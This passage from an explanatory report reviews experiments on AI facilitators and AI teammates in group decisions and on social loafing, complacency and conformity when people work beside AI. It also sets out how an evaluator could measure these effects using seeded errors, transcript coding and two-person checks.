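A group can raise the facts that favour the best option and still choose another one. For each group in the city task, Alsobay and colleagues added up the scores of the facts that members had raised to see which city came out ahead, then compared that city with the one the group chose.

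| | No help | Reminder | Human volunteer | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts raised favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Chance could explain the differences between columns in both rows. The gap between the rows is much larger. With GPT-4o, 63% of groups had raised enough evidence to put Eldoron ahead, but only 23% of groups chose it.

The table also shows that the facilitator had little chance of improving decisions. With its three additional facts, the evidence favoured Eldoron in 63% of groups, against 60% without help, so even groups that used their facts perfectly would have gained only about three percentage points. The facilitator encouraged members to share everything about every city, so some of the facts it brought out presumably favoured Myloria or Cragnio.

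Groups' choices were also more strongly associated with points lost by Myloria than with points gained by Eldoron. Each additional point for Eldoron was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of choosing it over Myloria, and each point lost by Myloria with about 2.1 times the odds. This correlation across groups doesn't prove what moved them, but it fits the idea that members kept judging the question by their early favourite, Myloria. If so, a facilitator might achieve more by asking what is wrong with Myloria than by asking for facts in general.

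In research on human groups, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) draw a similar distinction between discussing information and processing it. Their paper, *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, considers how intense and how biased each one is. An AI that increases the amount of discussion has therefore improved only one of four things that matter. *Does information sharing always improve team decision making?* likewise argues that sharing does not automatically lead to good decisions when members hold different information.

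In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, GPT-5 raised correct agreement from 32.6% to 56.5%. Because the task had an explicit rule, the experiment allows a closer look at how teams use what their members know. Each candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional, and members knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, and B and C had three each. All three members saw four of the attributes, and each also saw two that the others did not. A was ahead on the first member's sheet, B on the second's, and C on the third's.

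After a new message in the chat, the facilitator used one call to GPT-5 to score a summary, a nudge and a counter-argument from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment. If the highest score was above 70, a second call wrote the message in fewer than 75 words. If someone posted in the meantime, the facilitator discarded its message and started again.

For each member, the researchers worked out whether A was the clear choice given that person's own sheet and everything the group had raised. Their counts fall into two kinds of group:

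| | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members had the evidence for A | 15 groups, 9 chose A | 12 groups, 10 chose A | 19 groups, 13 chose A |
| At least one member did not | 31 groups, 6 chose A | 34 groups, 16 chose A | 27 groups, 13 chose A |

Everyone had the evidence in about a third of groups, both with GPT-5 (31 of 92) and without it (15 of 46). These groups chose A 74% of the time with GPT-5 and 60% without it. The difference was larger in groups where someone did not have the evidence, which chose A 48% of the time with GPT-5 and 19% without it. Those groups accounted for about 19 points of the 24-point gain in accuracy, and groups where everyone had the evidence accounted for about 5.

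Better sharing of named facts therefore explains little of the improvement. Members may have shared evidence in another form, since someone who writes that A is exceptional in three areas gives the team useful information without naming an attribute. Or the facilitator may mainly have helped members agree, and they often agreed on A because one member had supported A from the start. An employer would value help with sharing evidence more than help with agreeing, because help with agreeing could also produce more unanimous votes for the wrong candidate. An evaluator can partly distinguish the two by counting unanimous wrong votes as well as unanimous right ones.

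Among groups where at least one member had the evidence for A, 23 of the 40 with private facilitators chose A, as did 23 of the 41 with the shared facilitator. These similar rates give little support to Córdova and colleagues' suggestion that private facilitators may have been better at turning limited knowledge into correct votes.

### What the AI itself knows

Neither facilitator had seen any ratings or facts about the options. An AI teammate usually has some information of its own, and *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. In the study, 81 teams of students in Germany chose an airline pilot from four candidates. Of the 40 facts, 16 were common and 24 were unshared. Members memorised their sheets for ten minutes and then talked face to face for up to half an hour.

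Some teams had three people. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5 and had all 40 facts. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only the facts on that person's sheet. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team but did not tell the other members how much information it had.

| | Three people | Three people and fully informed AI | Two people and partly informed AI |
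|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts raised | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts raised | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Shared-information bias | 60% | 51% | 60% |
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 7 of 25 (28%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |

A random guess would be right 25% of the time, so only the teams with the fully informed AI did much better than guessing. Teams with the partly informed AI raised 50% more unshared facts than teams without AI, but their common facts rose by about the same proportion. The bias is a ratio, so it stayed at 60% and did not reflect the increase.

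The researchers adjusted the instructions for Alex, the fully informed AI, until it recommended the best candidate, so it would have been right almost every time on its own. By comparison, the teams did poorly, with only 68% choosing correctly. Of the 22 teams that got Alex to list all its facts, 18 chose correctly, compared with one of the other six. But the teams chose what to ask, and those that requested the full list may have been more careful in other ways. Alex also had a perfect memory, while the people relied on what they could recall, which may account for some of the rise in the number of facts raised.

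The partly informed AI gave its teams facts that nobody else had, but it recommended the wrong candidate. These teams questioned Alex more, trusted it less and took its advice only 41% of the time, compared with 79% for the fully informed version. Zercher and colleagues attribute this partly to members being unable to confirm facts that only Alex had, and they treat the mistrust as one reason these teams did no better than teams without AI. But the teams were right to reject Alex's recommendation. They still needed to combine its facts with their own, and although they discussed those facts at length, they mostly chose a candidate that a member had preferred beforehand. All eight teams that got the right answer had at least one member who had favoured the best candidate from the start.

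The two versions of Alex differed in both what they knew and how many people they worked with, which weakens the comparison. A cleaner test would keep three people in every team and vary only the AI's files. It would also include an AI that reports its facts without recommending anyone, to show whether the recommendation does harm.

An assistant with access to every candidate's complete file is like the fully informed Alex, and one that has read only the documents a single colleague uploaded is like the other Alex. An employer should test the version it will use. The usual theories of human groups also assume that each member knows only part of the information, which isn't true of a fully informed AI.

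### Why one facilitator helped and the other did not

The teammate experiment shows that what an AI knows can determine whether it helps. But knowledge can't be the main reason GPT-5 improved decisions and GPT-4o did not, because neither had information about the options. The GPT-5 and GPT-4o experiments differ in many other ways, and no study has yet varied these one at a time.

Starting preferences may well explain the difference between the two tasks. In the city task, every member's sheet favoured the same wrong option, while in the hiring task the three sheets favoured three different candidates, including the right one. Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but their groups with split preferences chose the best candidate 12% of the time, against 24% for groups whose sheets all favoured B. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues,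 2006) describes an experiment from 2002 in which disagreement did help. Half the groups found the best option when all three members began with different preferences, compared with 5% when one member disagreed with the other two and none when all three agreed on a wrong option.

That experiment had three options and three members, so a group in which everyone disagreed always contained someone who was right. To separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who favored the right answer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four candidates, so all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Groups that started out agreeing on a wrong candidate almost never found the best one. Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, mainly because it led to more intense discussion. It helped more when one member was right.

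The hiring task had both advantages, disagreement and a member whose sheet put the right candidate ahead. They can't explain the effect of GPT-5 by themselves, because the groups without AI had them too. But they may have helped the facilitator, because a summary or a nudge can keep an argument for A going if someone is already making it. In the city task, no member had a reason to start such an argument. Groups without AI did about equally well in both experiments, at 31% and 32.6%, which counts slightly against this explanation, although a correct decision required only a majority for the first figure and a unanimous vote for the second.

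Messages that argued against an early consensus are another possible cause. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that appointing a devil's advocate improved hidden-profile decisions, but warned that the benefit may shrink when the profile is harder. In the hiring experiment, these messages reached 76% of members with the shared facilitator and 56% of those with private facilitators. Accuracy was the same in both versions, so there is no sign that more of these messages led to better decisions.

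Timing may matter as well. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, in messages that averaged 79 words, and some members complained of repetition and of feeling rushed. GPT-5 posted only when its own scoring suggested a message would help. An experiment could isolate the effect of timing if the same model sent the same kinds of message in every group, on a fixed schedule in some groups and at times the model chose in others.

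GPT-5 is also the stronger model. But GPT-4o followed its instructions to get everyone to share and to keep track of the pros and cons, and its groups failed at a later step. A stronger model with those instructions might bring out more facts without changing what people did with them. The instructions for the shared version of GPT-5 also specified which member held which attributes, though not the ratings, so it could direct questions about teaching or funding to the right person. Its summaries listed the number of exceptional ratings for each candidate, which was the total that members needed to compare.

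Members of the hiring groups knew what counted as the best candidate, and each was paid $2.80, plus a $1.50 bonus if the whole group voted for that person. In the city task, members received a flat $3.75 and had to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered. Money alone is unlikely to explain the different results. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports a hidden-profile experiment with financial incentives and agreed preferences in which groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. Knowing the rule for judging candidates may matter more, because a member who has counted four exceptional ratings for A can prove to the others that A is the best.

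Finally, the two studies recorded decisions differently. In the city task, members reported what their group had decided, and in 254 of the 281 groups all the reports matched. In the hiring task, each member cast a separate final vote, so the AI could more easily affect whether the group was unanimous. Asking for private votes in both tasks and reporting majorities as well as unanimous decisions would show how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the scoring.

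An evaluator with a limited budget should probably vary the starting preferences first, since the evidence for their effect is strongest. Half the committees would get information sheets that all favour the same wrong candidate, and the other half would get sheets that favour different candidates. The evaluator would test both kinds of committee with and without the AI. If the AI helps only the committees that begin by disagreeing, the employer will know to use it when members start with different preferences.

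### Turning a conversation into counts

All these measures depend on someone deciding which facts each message contains, and asking the members afterwards is no substitute. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave real board members a hidden profile task. Their findings suggest that the participants were unaware of how biased their decision-making was.

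A coder works through the transcript with a numbered list of the facts. For each mention, the coder records who spoke, which fact they mentioned, and whether it was new or a repetition. When the AI has facts of its own, the coder should also note whether the person had the fact on their sheet or had just heard it from the AI. Zercher and colleagues marked whether each mention came before or after the team had used Alex, and found that teams discussed the facts more afterwards. Some of that increase may have come from people reading Alex's answers aloud.

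Two people coding the same transcript will sometimes disagree, and the percentage of matching codes can make their agreement look better than it is. Suppose that two coders each label 15 of 100 messages as agreeing with a choice, and their labels match on 90 of the 100. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would still have matched 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

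kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Córdova and colleagues coded 3,655 messages by hand and had two people code 22% of the transcripts independently. Kappa was 0.79 for messages that stated a specific fact and 0.66 for messages that expressed agreement with a choice.

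The lower figure matters because the AI had its strongest effect on messages of agreement, with nearly 60% more of them in groups that had it. Random disagreement between coders tends to obscure a difference between conditions, but a systematic bias could create one. A coder who sees the facilitator's messages knows that the group had AI, and may be quicker to read "OK, A then" as agreement. Removing the AI's messages before coding reduces this risk, though the coder may lose some context.

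Zercher and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works with more than two coders or with missing codes:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The coders' agreement (alpha) was 0.91 for the facts and 0.77 for how teams used the AI, such as whether they asked for advice or questioned an answer. Recognising a fact from a list is easier than judging what someone meant by a remark. The coders reached 0.91 on ten videos that they had worked on until they agreed well, so an evaluator who follows this method should check agreement again on new transcripts.

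A language model can do the coding much faster. Alsobay and colleagues gave GPT-4o each complete transcript and the list of 30 facts, so that it could recognise that a remark about bad parking referred to a city named earlier. They also coded five transcripts themselves, and the model's list of facts matched theirs exactly for 95% of the 272 messages. But 177 of those messages contained no facts, so a coder that always answered "none" would have matched 65% of the time. For the 95 messages that did contain a fact, the lists matched exactly 85% of the time.

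In all 14 mismatches, GPT-4o missed a fact that the researchers thought a member had implied. Alsobay and colleagues expect such errors to affect all conditions equally, but that might not hold if the AI changes how people phrase things. A member who answers a facilitator's request for information will probably state the fact outright, while a member of an unaided group may only allude to it. GPT-4o would then miss more facts in the groups without AI, which would make the facilitator's effect look larger than it is. To check, an evaluator can hand-code transcripts from each condition and compare GPT-4o's error rates.

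The city task also allowed another check on the coding. Facilitators had no facts of their own, so any fact in their messages should already have appeared in a member's message. Only 2 of 1,133 facilitator messages failed this check. The coding model had missed the member's original remark in one case and credited the facilitator with two facts too early in the other.

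## Testing whether people put in less effort

When the smallest individual contribution is low, an evaluator can't tell from that measure whether the committee member had nothing to add or had skipped the reading. The evaluator therefore has to measure effort separately, and research on social loafing offers several ways to do it.

### Separating lost effort from poor coordination

In 1913 Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, published measurements of how hard men pulled on a rope alone and in groups. *Increasing Productivity Through Social Structure* (Barefoot, Wiggins and colleagues, 1985) reports that one man alone averaged 139 pounds of force, three together 352 and eight together 546. At the solo rate, three men would have pulled 417 pounds and eight 1,112, so the groups reached 84% and 49% of their potential. The shortfall doesn't prove that anyone put in less effort, because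 eight people who pull at slightly different moments lose force even if each tries his hardest.

Latane, Williams and Harkins first had students clap and cheer together. Pairs produced 71% of their potential noise, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%, but this experiment also could not separate reduced effort from poor coordination. Their second experiment did so by using pseudo-groups, in which students shouted alone but thought others were shouting with them. Real pairs reached 66% of their potential and students with one imagined partner 82%, so about half of the pairs' loss came from reduced effort. Even one imagined partner made people try less hard, which matters for anyone who works with a single AI.

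A pseudo-group changes only what people believe about their partners. An evaluator can do the same with an AI without deceiving anyone. All the members of several hiring committees read the same files, and half of them learn beforehand that an AI will also check the files. The AI does check them, but nobody sees its output until everyone has finished reading. If the members who know about the AI read less carefully, the cause must be their expectation of help, since the AI has not yet given them any.

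### Why people ease off

Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies in *Social Loafing* (1993) and found that people put in less effort in a group than alone, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, so the average person in a group tried less hard than about two-thirds of the people working alone. People loafed more when nobody could evaluate their individual contributions, when they expected their co-workers to do well, when the task meant little to them, and when their work duplicated someone else's.

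Karau and Williams explained these patterns with the Collective Effort Model, in which people work hard only as far as they expect their effort to bring about something they value. Take a committee member deciding how closely to read the files. She must first expect that close reading will improve her own judgment of the candidates. Her judgment must then improve the committee's decision, the decision must bring the committee some benefit, such as a good new colleague, and some of that benefit must reach her. Finally, she has to care about it. In simplified form:

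effort = expectancy × instrumentality × value

Expectancy is the first link, from her effort to her own performance. Instrumentality covers the three links from her performance to a benefit for her, and value is how much she wants that benefit. Because the three terms are multiplied together, one weak link can remove most of her motivation. Motivation depends on fewer links when a person works alone.

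It is less certain how far this applies to group decisions. Barefoot and colleagues noted in 1985 that most studies of loafing had used physical tasks, so they ran seven experiments with a wider range of tasks. Students shouted 15% less loudly when they thought a partner was shouting too, but they clapped just as hard. Neither of the two experiments on decision-making clearly showed loafing. Paying people according to their results made no difference to loafing, which is hard to reconcile with a model that includes value as a term.

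People sometimes work harder with others than alone. In one of the seven experiments, students counted rapid tones through headphones. Their counts were off by an average of 0.43 tones when they worked alone and 0.32 when a partner was counting too. The pattern reversed when they had to divide their attention between tones that only they were counting and tones that they shared with the partner. Busy people may therefore loaf mainly by shifting effort from shared work to their own, and members of a hiring committee usually have plenty of their own work.

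The presence of others can also improve performance on simple, well-practised tasks (social facilitation), and people may make up for a partner they consider weak (social compensation). In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors who never saw each other's marks. Those with a partner spent more time and searched more of each image. An evaluator should therefore use statistical tests that can detect a rise in effort as well as a fall.

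### What to expect beside a capable AI

The model predicts more loafing as the AI gets better, because each person's effort makes less difference. Suppose a committee member who reads carefully, working alone, catches 80 of every 100 errors in the candidates' files. If an AI checks the files first and catches 95 of the 100, and the remaining five are no harder to spot than the rest, the same careful reading catches only four, one-twentieth as many as before.

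The HBS AI Institute describes a field experiment in which the researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua similarly predicted that recruiters would follow an AI's recommendations without deliberating if the AI seemed very good. If he is right, an employer that upgrades to a better model should test effort again, because a committee that checked the old model's work may stop checking the new one's.

Other factors in the model could reduce loafing. If the AI summarises the files while the people conduct the interviews, their work doesn't duplicate the AI's. Software that records who checked what may also make each person's contribution easier to evaluate.

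The evidence on responsibility is mixed. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people imagined a moral failure at work and rated how responsible they were for it. They gave themselves 47.8 points out of 100 if their partner was an AI and 40.8 if it was a human. But *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* (Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues, 2021) found that people who worked with a text-based assistant tended to cede responsibility to it. Both could be true, since someone might feel more responsible working with an AI than with a colleague, but less responsible than when working alone. To test for both effects, an evaluator has to compare people working with an AI to people working with a human partner and to people working alone.

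### Looking without seeing

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) used an inspection task to test whether people put in less effort when they work alongside a machine. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long.

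Some students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm named Panda had inspected the boards first, and saw a red mark on each defect it had supposedly found. Panda only appeared to take pictures, and the researchers had placed the marks. The boards came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects per block. Every defect was marked in the first three blocks, but five were left unmarked in the last. These five were seeded errors, and the students working alone saw the same five defects without marks.

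By most measures, the two groups worked equally hard. On average they uncovered between 87.5% and 92% of each board, and their search times fell with practice from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. Students in both groups reported putting in a lot of effort, doing a very good job and feeling responsible for the task. But those who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five missed defects, compared with 4.2 for those working alone, which means they overlooked more than twice as many.

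The participants probably moved the mouse over the boards as before but paid less attention to what it uncovered. Cymek and colleagues compare this with earlier research on airline pilots who looked at a display but failed to notice that the autopilot was in the wrong mode. A log of mouse movements can't show this lapse, and people may not notice it in themselves. Similarly, a hiring committee's log would show that every member opened every file and scrolled to the end, even if they had read less carefully.

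The result needs repeating with more people. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test for a drop in detection, and a two-sided test would give a value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The cause is also uncertain. The students may have tried less hard because they shared the task, or they may have learned from 72 correctly marked defects that Panda didn't make mistakes. Those working alone had also spent three blocks finding defects themselves, which is better practice than looking at marked ones. A third group that knew Panda had inspected the boards but saw no marks would have helped separate these explanations.

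Despite the loss of attention, students working with Panda found more defects than students working alone. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students' additional finds brought the total to about 94, or 98%, compared with about 80% for students working alone. An employer inspecting circuit boards might gladly accept less attention in return for finding more defects, but this would be less attractive if the few defects that Panda missed were the dangerous ones.

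An earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe found the opposite pattern. People filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. They filled about as many bags in all three conditions, but those working with the robot tended to report trying less hard. Reported effort and performance can therefore diverge in either direction, so an evaluator needs to measure both, and should give more weight to performance when people had a reasonable chance of failing.

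### Effort beside a language model

Few experiments have tested whether people loaf when working with a language model, and some of those did not include a comparison with people working without AI. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) did include one. Its 75 participants, nearly all informatics students, spent ten minutes listing ways to reduce food waste. Some worked alone. The others could press a button at any time to get three ideas from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and could copy any of them into their own list.

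The researchers scored each list twice, once with the copied ideas and once without them. People who had the AI did better than people who worked alone when the copied ideas counted, but when only their own ideas counted, they did no better and may have produced fewer. Both groups reported about the same mental workload. People with the AI also had to read, judge and choose among its suggestions, which a count of their own ideas would miss. The paper warns against mistaking such a shift in effort for social loafing. It also uses the term "smart loafing", from earlier research, for cutting effort to save mental resources and work more efficiently.

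Ju and Aral's advertising experiment likewise suggests that effort can shift from one part of a task to another. People with an AI partner edited text much less than people with a human partner, but they made 23% more edits to images. An evaluator who tracked only text edits would have seen a large drop in activity and missed the increase in image edits.

Those studies involved one person and an AI. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) observed 28 people in seven groups of four who brainstormed and evaluated ideas with a chatbot. Some members left work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas, and the researchers conclude that AI does not inherently increase loafing. All seven groups had the chatbot, however, so the study doesn't show whether people would have worked harder without it. Stieglitz and colleagues did find a tendency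 to loaf when working with their assistant, but all 102 participants had its help. They compared this loafing with people's loafing in general, whereas loafing is defined by comparison with doing the same task alone.

The effect may also depend on how the AI appears to the group. In a series of experiments, *Idle Minds* (Elshan, de Vreede and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect varied with how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compared three ways of including an AI in a discussion between two people. The person with the stronger preferences reported less loafing in the "roundtable" version than in the "peripheral" and "breakout" versions, while the other person reported no clear difference. The result for the person with stronger preferences is fragile, because the published test statistic corresponds to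 a p-value of 0.056, not the 0.046 printed beside it.

It is still unclear whether people in groups loaf when they work with current language models. The studies mostly rely on self-reports or counts of ideas, and either measure could have missed the kind of inattention found in the circuit-board study. Silence isn't a reliable sign of loafing either, since a talkative AI may simply leave people few chances to speak.

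### Loafing, complacency and delegation

If a committee member stops checking the AI's summaries, there are at least three possible reasons. She may be loafing because someone else shares the job. She may have become complacent, monitoring the AI too little because it has worked well so far, which can happen even to someone working alone. Or she may be delegating sensibly because the AI rarely errs on these summaries and her time is more useful elsewhere.

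Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, show how easily social loafing and complacency can be confused. They had 239 people make criminal-justice decisions with AI advice, and tried to induce "algorithmic loafing" by showing some of them a run of correct recommendations. These people did poorly when the AI then made a mistake. Complacency describes this better than social loafing, because the cause was the AI's good record.

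Whether delegation is sensible depends on what a check is worth:

value of a check = chance that the AI erred × chance of catching the error × cost of the error

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 2% of summaries, a careful check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of the errors, and the company loses 1,200 minutes of work to each uncaught error. A check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,200 = 19.2 minutes, more than the ten it takes, so the member should do it. If the AI erred in only 0.5% of summaries, a check would save an average of 4.8 minutes, and she would do better to skip it.

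A check is worth less when a colleague has already checked the summary just as carefully. The colleague leaves only a fifth of the errors, so if the two checks are independent, the second is worth 3.8 minutes. Skipping it looks like loafing but saves the company time. The danger is that both people reason this way, and each skips the check because they assume the other has done it.

An evaluator can separate loafing from complacency with four conditions. Every participant checks the same AI summaries, which contain planted errors. In a practice round, half the participants see the AI make a few mistakes and half see it make none. Within each half, some are solely responsible for checking, while the others know that a colleague in another room is checking too but never see the colleague's work.

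| | AI made mistakes in practice | AI made none in practice |
|---|---|---|
| One person responsible | A | B |
| Two people responsible | C | D |

If people catch fewer errors in condition B than in A, the AI's clean record has made them complacent. If they catch fewer in C than in A, they are loafing, leaving work to their colleague. Condition D shows whether the two effects add up or make each other worse. To test whether people also leave work to the AI, the evaluator can add the earlier comparison in which people expect the AI's help but can't yet see it.

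To distinguish sensible delegation from loafing or complacency, the evaluator also needs to measure which parts of the AI's work people check and how well they do on a second, separately scored task, such as writing interview questions. The evaluator tells everyone where the AI is weak. Suppose it is reliable on dates but often wrong about what a candidate did in a previous job. People who delegate sensibly will skip the dates, check the descriptions of previous jobs, and use the time they save to write better questions. People who are loafing or complacent are more likely to check less of everything without writing better questions.

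People can also keep putting in less effort after they lose access to the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems, about half of them with an AI, and then all did three more problems without it. Those who had used the AI solved 76% of the last three, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped problems more often, even though they could no longer leave the work to the AI and had no colleague to rely on. Losing a tool halfway through may be discouraging, so the difference might shrink with time. An employer could add a round without AI to any of these tests to see whether a committee that delegates well can still do the work itself.

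### Planting errors in the AI's output

Seeded errors are the best available test of attention, but a badly planned set can create the result the evaluator is looking for. The evaluator must first choose how often the AI should be wrong. Cymek describes a study in which people who checked a document after somebody else spent less time and missed more errors if the first person had been highly reliable, but not if that person had been less reliable. An AI that errs in a third of test cases will therefore keep a committee alert and hide the problem.

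Very rare errors cause a different problem, because people searching for rare targets miss many of them even when they work alone. This is one reason airport scanners sometimes insert fake images of weapons. The seeded errors should appear about as often as the AI's real ones, and a comparison group without AI should face the same errors at the same rate. Panda missed about 5% of defects, which is a reasonable error rate for modeling a good but imperfect system.

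At that rate, each committee can see only a few errors, so the evaluator needs many committees. Suppose that committees catch about 70% of errors and that 20 committees see five errors each. If all 100 results were independent, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. But some committees are more careful than others, so results from the same committee will be correlated. A moderate correlation of 0.2 would widen the margin to about 12 points. Doubling the number of committees would reduce it to about 9 points, while doubling the errors per committee would reduce it only to about 11 and might make people suspicious.

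The placement of the errors also affects what the test measures. Cymek and colleagues put all five of the machine's misses in the last quarter of the session, after a faultless run. This is a good test of how people respond once they trust a machine, but it can't show when their attention began to fall. People may also become more watchful after catching one error, in which case the fifth error doesn't measure the same thing as the first. An evaluator can spread the errors over several sessions, put them in a different order for each committee, and analyse the first one separately.

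Members must be able to catch each error using the material they are given. In a hiring test, the AI's summary might give a candidate five years of management experience when the file lists two, leave out a poor reference, or attribute one candidate's publication to another. The evaluator should first try the errors on people who work alone without AI. If they catch nearly all of them or nearly none, the test can detect little difference. A catch rate of around 70% or 80% leaves room for both improvement and decline.

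The evaluator should report both the share of seeded errors that people caught and the share of correct statements that they wrongly challenged. A committee that challenges everything in the summary will catch every seeded error, but it will also waste time on correct statements. In Cymek's first image-search experiment, inspectors with a partner found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms.

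Each member should mark errors privately before the discussion, so that the evaluator can tell a member who overlooked an error from one who noticed it and kept quiet. Scoring the errors people catch is also safer than rewarding them for seeming to work without the AI, because the reward gives them a reason to hide their reliance on it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses for solving problems independently, and looked for people who chose the independent option but gave the same answer as the AI. Some of these matches will be innocent, since a person and an AI can both be right.

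At the end, the evaluator should show members every seeded error, give them the correct information, and ask whether they noticed it and what they thought at the time. Errors should be seeded in constructed cases, because a false statement about a real applicant could keep that person from getting a job. If an organisation has to test live work, someone who knows where the errors are must be able to stop a decision before it takes effect, and must remove the false statements from the records afterwards. The evaluator should tell members in advance that tests will happen, but not when. This warning will probably make them more careful, so the comparison group needs it too. The evaluator should also tell members that the results won't count against them personally. Otherwise, the test will measure how they behave when their jobs depend on it.

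### When two people must check the AI

Organisations often require two people to check something important, expecting the second to catch what the first missed. Cymek calculates that if each person detects a fault 70% of the time and they work independently, at least one of them will detect it in 91% of cases (1 − 0.3²). Social loafing threatens this gain, because each person may put in less effort knowing that the other is also checking.

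*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested whether people check an automated system less when they believe a partner is checking it too. In a simulated chemical plant, 36 people worked with a system that diagnosed the state of the plant 144 times. They could open the raw data to verify each diagnosis, and they also had two other jobs to do. People who were solely responsible fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, compared with 85 for those who believed they had a partner checking too. The rate fell over the session for people who believed they had a partner and rose slightly for those working alone. The two groups reported similar motivation.

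Together, the two members of a pair covered 125 diagnoses, compared with the solo workers' 112. That difference could be due to chance, although with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. If both members had kept up the solo rate and independently chosen which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137.

A later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included automation failures and tested a way to keep people from reducing their effort. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as those working alone, and pairs did better than one person. This fits the Collective Effort Model, in which people work harder if somebody can evaluate their individual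 contribution.

It may also help to hide the two checkers' results from each other. In research on chemical quality control that Cymek reviews, people who received a highly reliable first checker's verdicts did much less checking themselves, but people who couldn't see the other's verdicts did not reduce their effort. In Cymek's second experiment, inspectors who saw a partner's marks spent less time searching than the first inspectors. But they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms, so seeing the first person's work had some benefit. Pairs still found more than single inspectors under both arrangements.

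The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name on a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they may exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The rule does not cover AI used in hiring, although the Act classes that as high-risk too. The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so an organisation should check the current text.

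Having two people confirm a match "separately" helps if that means neither sees the other's verdict first. But both still see the AI's proposed match, which limits their independence. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of false matches will get past both people. If they make the same mistakes because the two faces look alike, 30% will, and the second person will catch none of the first person's mistakes.

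The Act's recitals suggest that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people pressed a button, but the circuit-board experiment shows that even a detailed record of searching may reveal little about attention. To test whether the rule works, an organisation could mix known false matches into a set of constructed cases and have some people check the cases alone and others in pairs. It should score each person as well as each pair, because if a pair catches no more false matches than one person would have, the second check doubles the labour without adding protection.

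## Testing whether people give way to the AI or to each other

A committee member can read every file, notice that the AI's summary is wrong, and still vote for the AI's candidate. She may assume that the AI knows better, or she may not want to hold up two colleagues who have already agreed. Measures of effort won't detect this, because she read the files. Methods from research on conformity can detect it and, to some extent, distinguish between the two reasons.

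### Asch's lines

The psychologist Solomon Asch devised the best-known test, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a line on another card. All but one were working for Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer, and the one real participant, who sat near the end of the row, had to answer after hearing most of them.

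People who match such lines without pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, and some gave in nearly every time. Those who yielded all underestimated how often they had, which is a reason not to measure conformity by asking people afterwards.

Adding opponents made little difference beyond three. Participants gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. With four to fifteen opponents, the figure stayed between 31% and 37%. If people treated an AI like another person, an AI that contradicted a committee member on a plain fact would have little effect alone but more once a colleague sided with it.

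Participants made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room gave the right answer. In some groups the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's, and participants' errors still fell to 9%. When an ally supported participants for six rounds and then began to agree with the majority, participants gave in about as often as people who had never had an ally. They gave in less often if the ally instead left the room for an appointment.

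In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, each facing five confederates. The error rate was 33%, but it fell to 25% among participants who earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, in which the average error rate was 25%.

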